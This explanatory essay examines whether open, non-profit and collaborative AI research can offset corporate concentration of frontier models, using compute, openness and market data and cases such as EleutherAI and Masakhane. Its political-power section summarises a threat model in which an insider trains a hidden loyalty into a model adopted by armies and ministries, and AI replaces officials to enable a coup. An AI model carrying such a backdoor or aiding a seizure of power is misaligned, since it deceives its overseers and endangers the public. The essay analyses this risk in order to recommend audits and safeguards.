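# Open, grant-funded and collaborative research as a counterweight to concentration in frontier AI

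## What frontier AI research needs and who does it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today these are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build them and control most of the machines needed to do so. Writers on AI policy call it concentration when a small number of organisations control frontier models or what it takes to build them.

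Online volunteer groups, non-profit institutes, universities and state laboratories also do AI research, and some groups work with companies under joint grants. They rely on donations, public money and borrowed computers, and they usually publish what they make. People disagree about whether this work can offset concentration. The answer depends a good deal on how much it costs to build a model and how much of the finished model its builder releases.

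### Compute, data, people and software

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* lists three inputs to modern AI research: data, skilled people and computing power.

Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centres link together by the thousand. Training a model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, which the chips carry out in parallel. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single H100, an AI chip sold by the American company Nvidia.

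Training data is mostly text. Developers gather web pages, scientific papers and computer code, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large training set today contains trillions of tokens.

Skilled people are scarce because much of what they know is not written down. They learned it by running experiments and take it with them when they change jobs. They are also expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the full development cost of several frontier models of that time. Computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent.

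Frontier AI research also needs software engineering to keep a thousand chips working on one calculation for weeks and to restart it when a machine fails. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this work at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that trained a family of language models of the same name. Even with custom code, training the larger model used about 41 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed. Unstable machines stretched one stage from hours into days and delayed another by at least a day.

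### Pre-training and post-training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are determined during training, and a program that uses them to predict the next token of a text.

Pre-training comes first and costs the most. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The result, called a base model, continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks.

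Post-training makes a pretrained model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions paired with good answers and learns to imitate them. Preference tuning uses two answers to the same question and shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a problem, and a program or a second model scores them. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because a program can check the answer.

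Few developers say how long each step takes. Ettinger and colleagues do, for the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters:

| Stage | Training material | H100 chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, with extra mathematics, code and question answering | 512 per run | About 1.5 days |
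| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, many from long documents | 1,024 | About 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Model answers with written-out reasoning | 256 in each of four runs | About 2 days, with evaluation |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 64 per run | 18 hours of computing, several days in practice |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems for the model to attempt | 224 in a later extension | About 5 days, plus 21 in the extension |

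The whole sequence, without the later extension, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes salaries and the experiments on smaller models that the team used to develop its recipe. It is also small by the standards of the leading companies. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described highly capable models that take hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create.

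Pre-training uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pre-training text at 23.7 terabytes and its post-training data at 180 gigabytes, about 130 times less. The gap in compute is smaller. The 21-day extension of reinforcement learning that produced the improved Olmo 3.1 used more than a tenth of the chip-time of the original pre-training run. Still, a group that could never afford pre-training can often afford some post-training if someone else provides a base model.

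### Degrees of openness

Access to a model depends on how its developer releases it. With closed access, the company keeps the parameters on its own machines and sells use of the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to the model and receive replies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Claude and GPT as examples. Customers see the model's output, and the company can change the model or cut off access.

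An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Examples include Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the models of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Users can inspect the parameters, train the model further and keep using it if the developer disappears, but they do not get the full training data and code.

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. Examples include Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, and the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For one OLMo release, Ettinger and colleagues published the training text, the larger pools they drew it from, the software, the training logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Other releases are only partly open. Nvidia, for instance, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

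A downloadable model can still come with licence conditions. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the work. Under the licence for the Chinese model Kimi K3, businesses that earn more than $20 million and offer the model as a service need a separate agreement.

"Open source" has a stricter meaning than everyday use suggests. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written an Open Source AI Definition. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To allow this, a developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they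 cannot share, so a system can meet the definition without being fully open in the way Pythia is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe the definition requires.

A model's weights are enough to run it, but reproducing it also requires the training data and code. Many questions about how a model came to behave as it does cannot be answered from the weights alone.

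Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* suite to study how training shapes a model's behaviour. It has sixteen models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each. All were trained on public data in the same order, although half used a version with near-duplicates removed. The team tested whether a passage's place in that order affects how likely the model is to memorise it, and found that it does not. They also repeated the last part of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine, which lowered the model's score on a test of gender bias. Neither experiment is possible on a model whose training data and checkpoints are secret. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used Pythia because the other public suites lacked a consistent data set or enough checkpoints.

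Full openness also lets researchers run controlled experiments. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) retrained a small OLMo 2 model from scratch with ten deliberate changes and compared it with the original, which was trained the same way without them. When training data is secret, experimental results can be unreliable. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies of reinforcement learning on open-weight models in which meaningless rewards improved test scores as much as correct ones. One possible reason is that the undisclosed training data already included the test questions, but outsiders have no sure way to check.

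Most of this work uses small models, and results do not always carry over to large ones. For example, the Pythia models showed a link between how often a term appears in the training data and how well the model handles questions about it, but only in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, and only after almost half of the training.

### Who does the research

A company laboratory is the research arm of a business, which funds it from revenue and investors' money. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team. A non-profit institute, such as the Allen Institute for AI, also employs its researchers but has no shareholders to pay. In a volunteer community, people contribute unpaid, mostly online, and anyone with the time and skill can join. EleutherAI started this way and became a non-profit institute in 2023. It now lists 15 full- and part-time staff alongside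 its volunteers.

A university consortium pools the people and machines of several universities, often with government backing. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A public laboratory is state-owned or state-funded, and its main asset for AI is often a supercomputer, as at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In an academic-industrial programme, universities or institutes do research with companies under a shared grant or agreement. Joint work, broadly defined, is common. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) attributes about a fifth of large machine-learning models since 2012 to collaborations.

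Projects often fit more than one of these categories. BigScience, which produced the language model BLOOM in 2022, had more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), the company Hugging Face coordinated the project and the French government subsidised its time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The project was still community-driven, because people outside the organising body did a substantial part of the work and could propose or lead parts of it. However, developers build most open models more or less alone, and outsiders join in after the release.

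### From published research to closed models

Universities once led AI research and built the first software frameworks for deep learning, the technique behind today's models. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) recounts how Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch displaced those frameworks, Theano and Caffe. Companies also hired a growing share of new AI PhDs from North American universities, from 21 per cent in 2004 to nearly 70 per cent by 2020, according to Brookings.

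For years the companies continued to publish their research. Fortune (2015) reported that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu often shared their AI work in papers, though commercial interests guided it. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in GPT and most other language models, and anyone could use it.

OpenAI began as a reaction to commercial control. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, and OpenAI (2015) promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). Fearing misuse, it withheld the trained model, the data set and the training code, and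 released only a much smaller version. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision unusual for a field that was normally very open about sharing trained models. OpenAI released larger versions in steps over the following months and, having seen no significant misuse, finally released the full weights.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In June 2020 it offered access through an API instead, for three reasons (OpenAI, 2020): sales would help pay for research, few organisations other than big companies could run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API but could not recall published weights. That September it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, for use in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft (2020)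 described the licence as exclusive.

The idea of rebuilding a withheld model predated GPT-3. In May 2019, OpenAI judged that many groups could already train something like a mid-sized GPT-2, but GPT-3 required far more compute than most of them had. In July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened its API, the volunteers who became EleutherAI set out to make a public replication of GPT-3 anyway. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most of these volunteers were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

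## How concentrated frontier AI is and why that worries people

Companies now make nearly all the AI models that specialists consider important, and five of them own most of the AI chips. But the five laboratories with the most compute probably use less than half the world's total, and several of them have models of about the same quality.

### Who makes the models

The most quoted figure on this concentration comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025, or 91.6 per cent. Companies and universities made five together, universities made one on their own, and other organisations made two. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

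Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI development, compiles the list behind these counts. It selects models by hand, using criteria such as an advance on the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations. The list is therefore incomplete, and the totals change as Epoch adds older models. "Notable" models also include some that are not at the frontier, since a modest academic model can qualify if many researchers cite it. A company that releases a new version every few months is counted each time.

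A 91.6 per cent share for companies means that universities and non-profits rarely produce the models that shape the field, but it would not amount to concentration if hundreds of equal firms divided it. Outsiders can also learn less about those models than they once could. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and published it under an open-source licence for four. For several of the models that took the most compute to train, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developers disclosed neither the parameter count nor the size of the training data.

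### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Ownership of compute is more concentrated than the production of models. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

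Epoch gets these figures by estimating how many AI chips the main suppliers have sold and dividing them among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own studies of data centres. It then converts every chip to H100-equivalents based on how many simple operations it can perform per second at its peak. One of Google's recent chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance depends on the task, and the data leave out some owners. A shorter Epoch post put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60 per cent, so the rise is more certain than the exact level.

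Supply is more concentrated further up the chain. Stanford HAI notes that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

However, the share of chips a company owns can differ from the share its AI laboratory uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta devote much of theirs to advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and uses such as video generation, biology and choosing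 what appears in social media feeds.

Epoch published more careful estimates in September 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The evidence behind them varies a good deal in quality, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes clear:

| Laboratory | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's own figure for its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts |
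| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's total, with a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's total, with a rough estimate of the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Company statements about two data centres in Memphis |

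The OpenAI estimate is among the most reliable. Epoch converted the electrical capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched Nvidia's sales in each period. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gave almost the same answer, 1.64 million.

The five estimates add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five laboratories used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the share was about 51 per cent. So Epoch's earlier conclusion that the five use less than half holds with the shorter installation time, but not quite with the longer one.

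### How close the leaders are to one another

No company appears to be pulling away from the others, since none has clearly better models on the Arena leaderboard. Arena shows people two anonymous answers to their request, asks which is better, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. A year earlier, about 97 points had separated the top four, according to Stanford HAI.

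Under the standard chess rating formula, a model that leads another by Δ points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). A 97-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means the leader wins about 53 per cent of the time, an advantage few users would notice.

Leaderboards are imperfect because companies can test several versions of a model in private and publish the best one, and because training on Arena-style conversations raises a model's score there without necessarily making it better at anything else. But other measures also put the leaders close together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 on its capability index, which combines many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164.

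Leads have also been short. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) note that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that outscored the original version. One was xAI, whose Grok-2 reached the top three within 17 months of the company's founding. Korinek and Vipra conclude that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders.

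Building a leading model now takes a very large sum of money. The four companies at the top of the Arena table in March 2026 are all among the five best-resourced laboratories in Epoch's table. Customers can choose between several good models, but only because several very rich organisations compete to make them. The best open-weight models are some months behind.

### Why a lead might feed on itself

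The first reason to expect more concentration is that a company pays to train a model once, however many customers it has, while answering one more question costs little by comparison. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, a company with 10 million customers must recover $100 from each of them, and a company with 500 million must recover $2. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. A company can also spread the cost of a general-purpose model across many industries, including legal work, programming and customer service.

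In an early version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Vipra argued that these forces create a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. A year later they described fierce competition and treated greater concentration as a future possibility. Developing frontier models was still expensive in 2025, when Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, most of it on research and training, against revenue of $4.5 billion.

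Models age quickly, which weakens the advantage of large companies. A company that spreads the cost of a model over 500 million customers has to pay for a new one within months, when a rival releases something better. Cheaper training also helps smaller developers. Stanford HAI notes that the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But matching a 2025 model on some tests is much easier than building the most capable model, and the leading companies can use the same savings to train something larger.

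Revenue is the second way a lead can grow, because it pays for the compute to build better models, which bring in more revenue. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two.

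Epoch illustrates where this could lead with a simple calculation. Suppose two companies together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Each year their share grows by a factor of 4/3, so after t years it is

20% × (4/3)^t.

That gives a share of 27 per cent after one year, 36 after two, 47 after three, 63 after four and 84 after five. The share doubles in about two and a half years. About six months after the fifth year, the formula passes 100 per cent, which is impossible, so before then either the two companies must slow down to the pace of the whole industry or the industry must speed up to theirs.

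The starting point is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, on the September estimates and assuming a three-month installation time. The growth rates are less certain. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the companies' compute grew in step with their spending, OpenAI's share of the world total would double in just under four years and Anthropic's in about a year and a half. But spending is a rough guide to compute, because better chips give more computing power for the same money, while rental prices rose about 30 per cent in 2026.

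The cycle of revenue and compute could stop if physical supply runs short. Epoch AI expected the industry's investment in AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leaders had taken over the compute that others now use, continued fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. The cycle could also stop if investors refuse to pay, since the planned data centres cost far more than the laboratories earn. But in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI looked at Anthropic's expansion and judged that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

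Competition can break the cycle too. Korinek and Vipra observed in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, leaving nothing to pay for training. Customers also switch providers. The Next Web reported that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue more than doubled to $11.6 billion, passing OpenAI's $6.7 billion for the first time despite OpenAI's early lead in users. OpenAI made an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter. But losses on that scale also show how price competition can end in concentration, because only companies with very patient investors can survive it.

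The third possible source of a growing lead is AI that speeds up AI research. A company can use its newest model internally before anyone else has access to it. If the model helps researchers write code, run experiments and find better training methods, the next model arrives sooner, and a lead of a few months could turn into a large gap in ability. OpenAI's researchers use such tools heavily. Epoch AI found that the value of their coding-agent use, priced as if they were outside customers, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. This measures how much they use the tools and doesn't show how much faster their research goes as a result.

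Research also needs chips. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI agents produce ideas faster than the company can test them, compute will again limit progress. Rivals narrow the gap by buying access to the same models after release, reading published research and hiring people who know the methods. A company could stop rivals from buying access to its best model by keeping it to itself.

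### Market power

Market power is a company's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing customers. Korinek and Vipra examine two ways AI companies could gain it. The market might tip, meaning that one supplier gets so far ahead that the others drop out. Or a company might integrate vertically, owning several stages of production, such as the data centres, the model and the office software that uses it. It could then give its own model better terms than a competitor's.

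Many of the ties that concern competition authorities already existed in 2024. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Google's parent company and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to back its rivals. Microsoft also hired most of the staff of a smaller laboratory, Inflection AI, and paid it $650 million for a licence. Regulators suspected that this deal was a disguised takeover.

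The laboratories now depend on one another for computing power. Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing models that compete with Anthropic's. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, for $1.25 billion a month. This may be a sign of a healthy market, since a company with spare chips would rather rent them to a rival than leave them idle. It also means that the company supplying a laboratory's computing power may have reasons to want that laboratory to fail. Smaller customers are in a weaker position because they cannot offer billions of dollars for a long contract and must take whatever capacity the large laboratories leave.

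Korinek and Vipra concede that concentration won't matter much if AI has little economic impact, as some economists were predicting in 2024. AI revenue over the past two years makes that prediction harder to defend. Competition law is a familiar remedy for market power, and so far customers have had several suppliers and rapidly improving products.

### Political power

A company or president with sole control of very capable AI might be able to rule people, not just overcharge them as a monopolist does. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this worry most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought.

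One argument starts from the fact that seizing a country takes many people. Soldiers must follow orders and officials must keep the state running, so they can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove that protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. An insider at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that armed forces and ministries then adopt, unaware of the loyalty. A small group could also keep to itself a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use it before others had a defence.

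Concentration makes exclusive access to frontier AI easier to exploit, since that access isn't very useful unless a group has a real lead over everyone else. It also raises the damage a model with a hidden loyalty could do, because more institutions would be running the same model. The number of companies matters less when a government is plotting to seize power, and merging all frontier development into a single state project could even increase that danger.

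The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that AI will become able to replace soldiers and officials, including in work that requires physical force, and the second is that somebody could get far enough ahead of rivals to seize power. The close scores on Arena are evidence against the second, but they cover only models that companies have released, and AI-assisted research could open a gap that outsiders would not see. Even a small probability of a coup is enough for Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's case for precautions, because the harm would be so large and so hard to reverse.

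They recommend forbidding AI systems from helping with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems. Korinek and Vipra likewise expect that market concentration would become political power if AI could do any intellectual work a person can, and they see competition policy as one check on it. Some safety researchers see the same dangers as a reason to prefer having fewer developers to supervise.

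### The research agenda

A less dramatic worry is that whoever controls the chips decides which questions get researched. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson made this case in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023). They showed that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They feared that commercial motives would increasingly steer the field, and that the public would lack alternatives to tools that companies designed for profit.

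Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI for selling advertising or automating customer service has an obvious business case, while research on rare diseases, long-term adaptation to climate change or languages with little digital text usually does not. Such projects struggle for resources inside a company even when its researchers care about them. Universities should take up these neglected questions, but a shortage of compute limits what they can do. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone.

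The pattern may extend to safety research. Chesterman and Loy cite evidence that companies concentrate on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and give less support to studying problems like bias after it. Companies have good reasons to test a product before selling it, so this is weak evidence of neglect. The lack of post-release research is more troubling when outsiders cannot do it because they lack the training data or the compute.

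AlphaFold is the best evidence that a profit-seeking company can do patient basic science. Google DeepMind's system predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that had held up biochemists for half a century, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But nobody can observe what researchers would have studied if universities had held more of the chips. Counts of models and spending therefore show who is able to set the research agenda, but not how far it has moved.

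### Rich and poor universities

The shortage of compute hurts lower-ranked universities more than top-ranked ones. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, uses about 171,000 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences to compare participation after 2012, when deep learning unexpectedly took off, with an estimate of what it would have been otherwise. Large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences, while universities ranked between 201 and 500 lost ground.

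One reason was compute, since deep learning favored those who could afford large experiments. Another was that companies writing papers with academics mostly chose partners at elite universities, giving those researchers access to machines and data beyond what their own institutions could buy. The study covers a period before ChatGPT, when a university laboratory could still train a competitive model, so its numbers describe the early divide better than the current one.

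The advantage has lasted. Chesterman and Loy cite more recent research finding that participation in the leading AI conferences correlates with access to specialised hardware. The correlation doesn't show how much of this is due to the hardware, because better-paid staff and stronger students tend to be in the same places. But it does mean that support for "academia" can easily go to the universities that need it least, particularly if companies pick the partners.

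Researchers at poorer universities, and in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often rely on the free versions of commercial AI systems. Companies can slow, restrict or withdraw these versions at any time, which makes it hard to plan a two-year study or repeat someone else's. Cheap AI tools do give these researchers help with programming, statistics and writing that once required a well-staffed laboratory. They help most where electricity and internet connections are reliable and people can work in English.

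## The case for research run by open communities

EleutherAI is the best-known example of AI research by an open community. In 2020, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao used the chat service Discord to start the group's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They believed that outsiders should be able to use and study such a model, and that secrecy would hide its dangers. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy said the group could do the most good by giving academics access, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

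The volunteers first assembled the Pile, 800 gigabytes of training text, and then released a series of language models. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in early 2022 with 20 billion parameters. No public English-language model was bigger at the time, but the group never reached its goal of matching the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

By early 2023 Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture, a new AI safety research organisation, and other core members had taken jobs elsewhere. EleutherAI explained that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a 40-hour working week. It therefore became a non-profit institute, funded by donations and grants, and more than twenty regular contributors went full-time. Its backers included Hugging Face, the image-generation company Stability AI and two GPU rental companies, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI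 went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Large models were easier to get by then, so the institute shifted from building them to studying how they learn and behave.

EleutherAI now gives two reasons for its work. It does not want decisions about AI left to the employees of a few companies that build it for profit. In *Building the Global Research Community*, it also objects to "a small, elite circle" having a monopoly on influential research. The first reason is about power, and the second is about knowledge, meaning who can find things out and check them. Supporters of open communities often make both claims, but evidence for one may be irrelevant to the other.

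### Checking what companies claim

Outsiders can test a claim about a model only if they have the necessary materials, such as its training data or evaluation code. Stella Biderman made this argument to a US Senate forum in 2023 as EleutherAI's executive director, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. Anyone can search the training data of EleutherAI's models, so writers can find out whether it includes their work, and researchers can check whether a model's output is new or copied from the training data. Biderman also noted that different papers sometimes reported different scores for the same model on the same test. Researchers need to see the evaluation code and set-up to explain such differences.

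Her main example of the harm done by secrecy was Minerva, a mathematics model that Google built in 2022 and did not let mathematicians use. Academics who helped Google build a successor, Baldur, lost access to it when the project ended. EleutherAI trained an open counterpart, and researchers at more than a dozen American universities wrote to say how it would help them. Paid API access would have met most of their needs, so the better argument for openness is that no API would have shown them whether a given problem was in Minerva's training data.

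This argument depends on findings about open models also holding for closed ones. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends this assumption by arguing that the first dangerous AI might be a scaled-up version of a model like GPT-3, in which case safety researchers could learn about it early by studying such a model. This defence weakens as the leading companies' training methods diverge from public ones. Someone studying Pythia can learn how language models memorise text in general, but can't audit GPT or Claude that way. EleutherAI also said it would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

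Some scientists expect openness to make research faster as well as easier to check. Ben Recht, a computer scientist, calls the mechanism "frictionless reproducibility" in *Public Intelligence*, a 2026 post on his blog, argmin. When code and data are public and everyone competes on the same test, each group can start from the best existing result. Recht recalls that at first only Google could train good models for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, but in less than a year a person could build one on a desktop computer. He considers similar savings guaranteed for language models. That claim is too strong, since image models of that period were tiny by comparison, but the example shows how quickly costs can fall once many people work on the same problem.

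### Training people whom elite institutions miss

EleutherAI also claims that working in public teaches people to do research. Phang and colleagues describe a server with no formal membership, where almost all discussion is written in channels anyone can read. A newcomer in another time zone can follow a project from the first idea, including the failed experiments that papers usually leave out, and then offer to help. Phang and colleagues saw people with little background in computer science become core contributors or lead projects within weeks.

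Open communities can widen the field much only if credentials and location, more than lack of time or money, keep talented people out. The evidence is mixed. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the success stories are anecdotes, and they also describe volunteers who lost interest, delivered work late or never delivered it. EleutherAI now asks people who are still learning about AI research mainly to observe on its server, though each summer it runs a five-week online programme in which experienced researchers mentor beginners. It counts more than 200 active members a month and 30 countries in its community, and has distributed over $1 million to community projects. These figures measure participation, which is easier than building a research career.

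EleutherAI also helps other groups set their own research agendas. One is the Data Provenance Initiative, whose volunteers trace where training data came from, who made it and under what licence. Supporting such groups does more for independence from the leading AI companies than training individuals does, because newly trained researchers may well take jobs at those companies. Training can therefore increase the number of people able to do AI research without reducing the companies' influence.

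### Languages without a market

Masakhane, whose name roughly means "we build together" in isiZulu, is a community that develops language technology for African languages. When it began in 2018, African institutions accounted for only five of the 2,695 affiliations at that year's five main conferences on language processing, although Africa has more than 2,000 languages.

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) explains why a language with many speakers can still lack good technology. For a pair such as English and French, plentiful text makes good translation software possible, and people who use the software produce more text. For many African languages, this cycle never starts. In 2020, Kiswahili had about 98 million speakers and 59,000 Wikipedia articles, compared with six million articles in English. Luo had four million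 speakers and no articles. Researchers from elsewhere can't easily fix this, because they often can't find good sources, recognise a bad translation or judge the finished system.

Masakhane had speakers of African languages do every part of the work. It required no qualifications, taught people to train a translation model on a free Google service, and grew to more than 400 participants in about a year. Participants published 46 benchmarks, most of them for translation from English into 39 African languages. More than ten participants later published their own papers at conference workshops.

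The speakers also found faults that automatic tests had missed. Most of the models had learned from missionary texts, and the standard test used more text of the same kind. Volunteers therefore corrected the models' translations of a Covid-19 survey, and the team compared each translation with its corrected version. The comparison used BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases two texts share:

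| Language | Training sentences | BLEU on missionary text | BLEU on the survey, against speakers' corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 39 | 86 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 35 | 12 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31 | 15 |
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22 | 0.3 |

The Yoruba and Igbo models would have looked similar to an engineer who spoke neither language. The Igbo data mixed several dialects, but the person correcting the output had to choose one. The survey had only 39 questions and statements, and most languages had a single evaluator, so the exact scores mean little. The gap was much smaller on a set of translated talks, at 49 against 34. But the Dendi model was plainly useless, and its score on missionary text did not show that.

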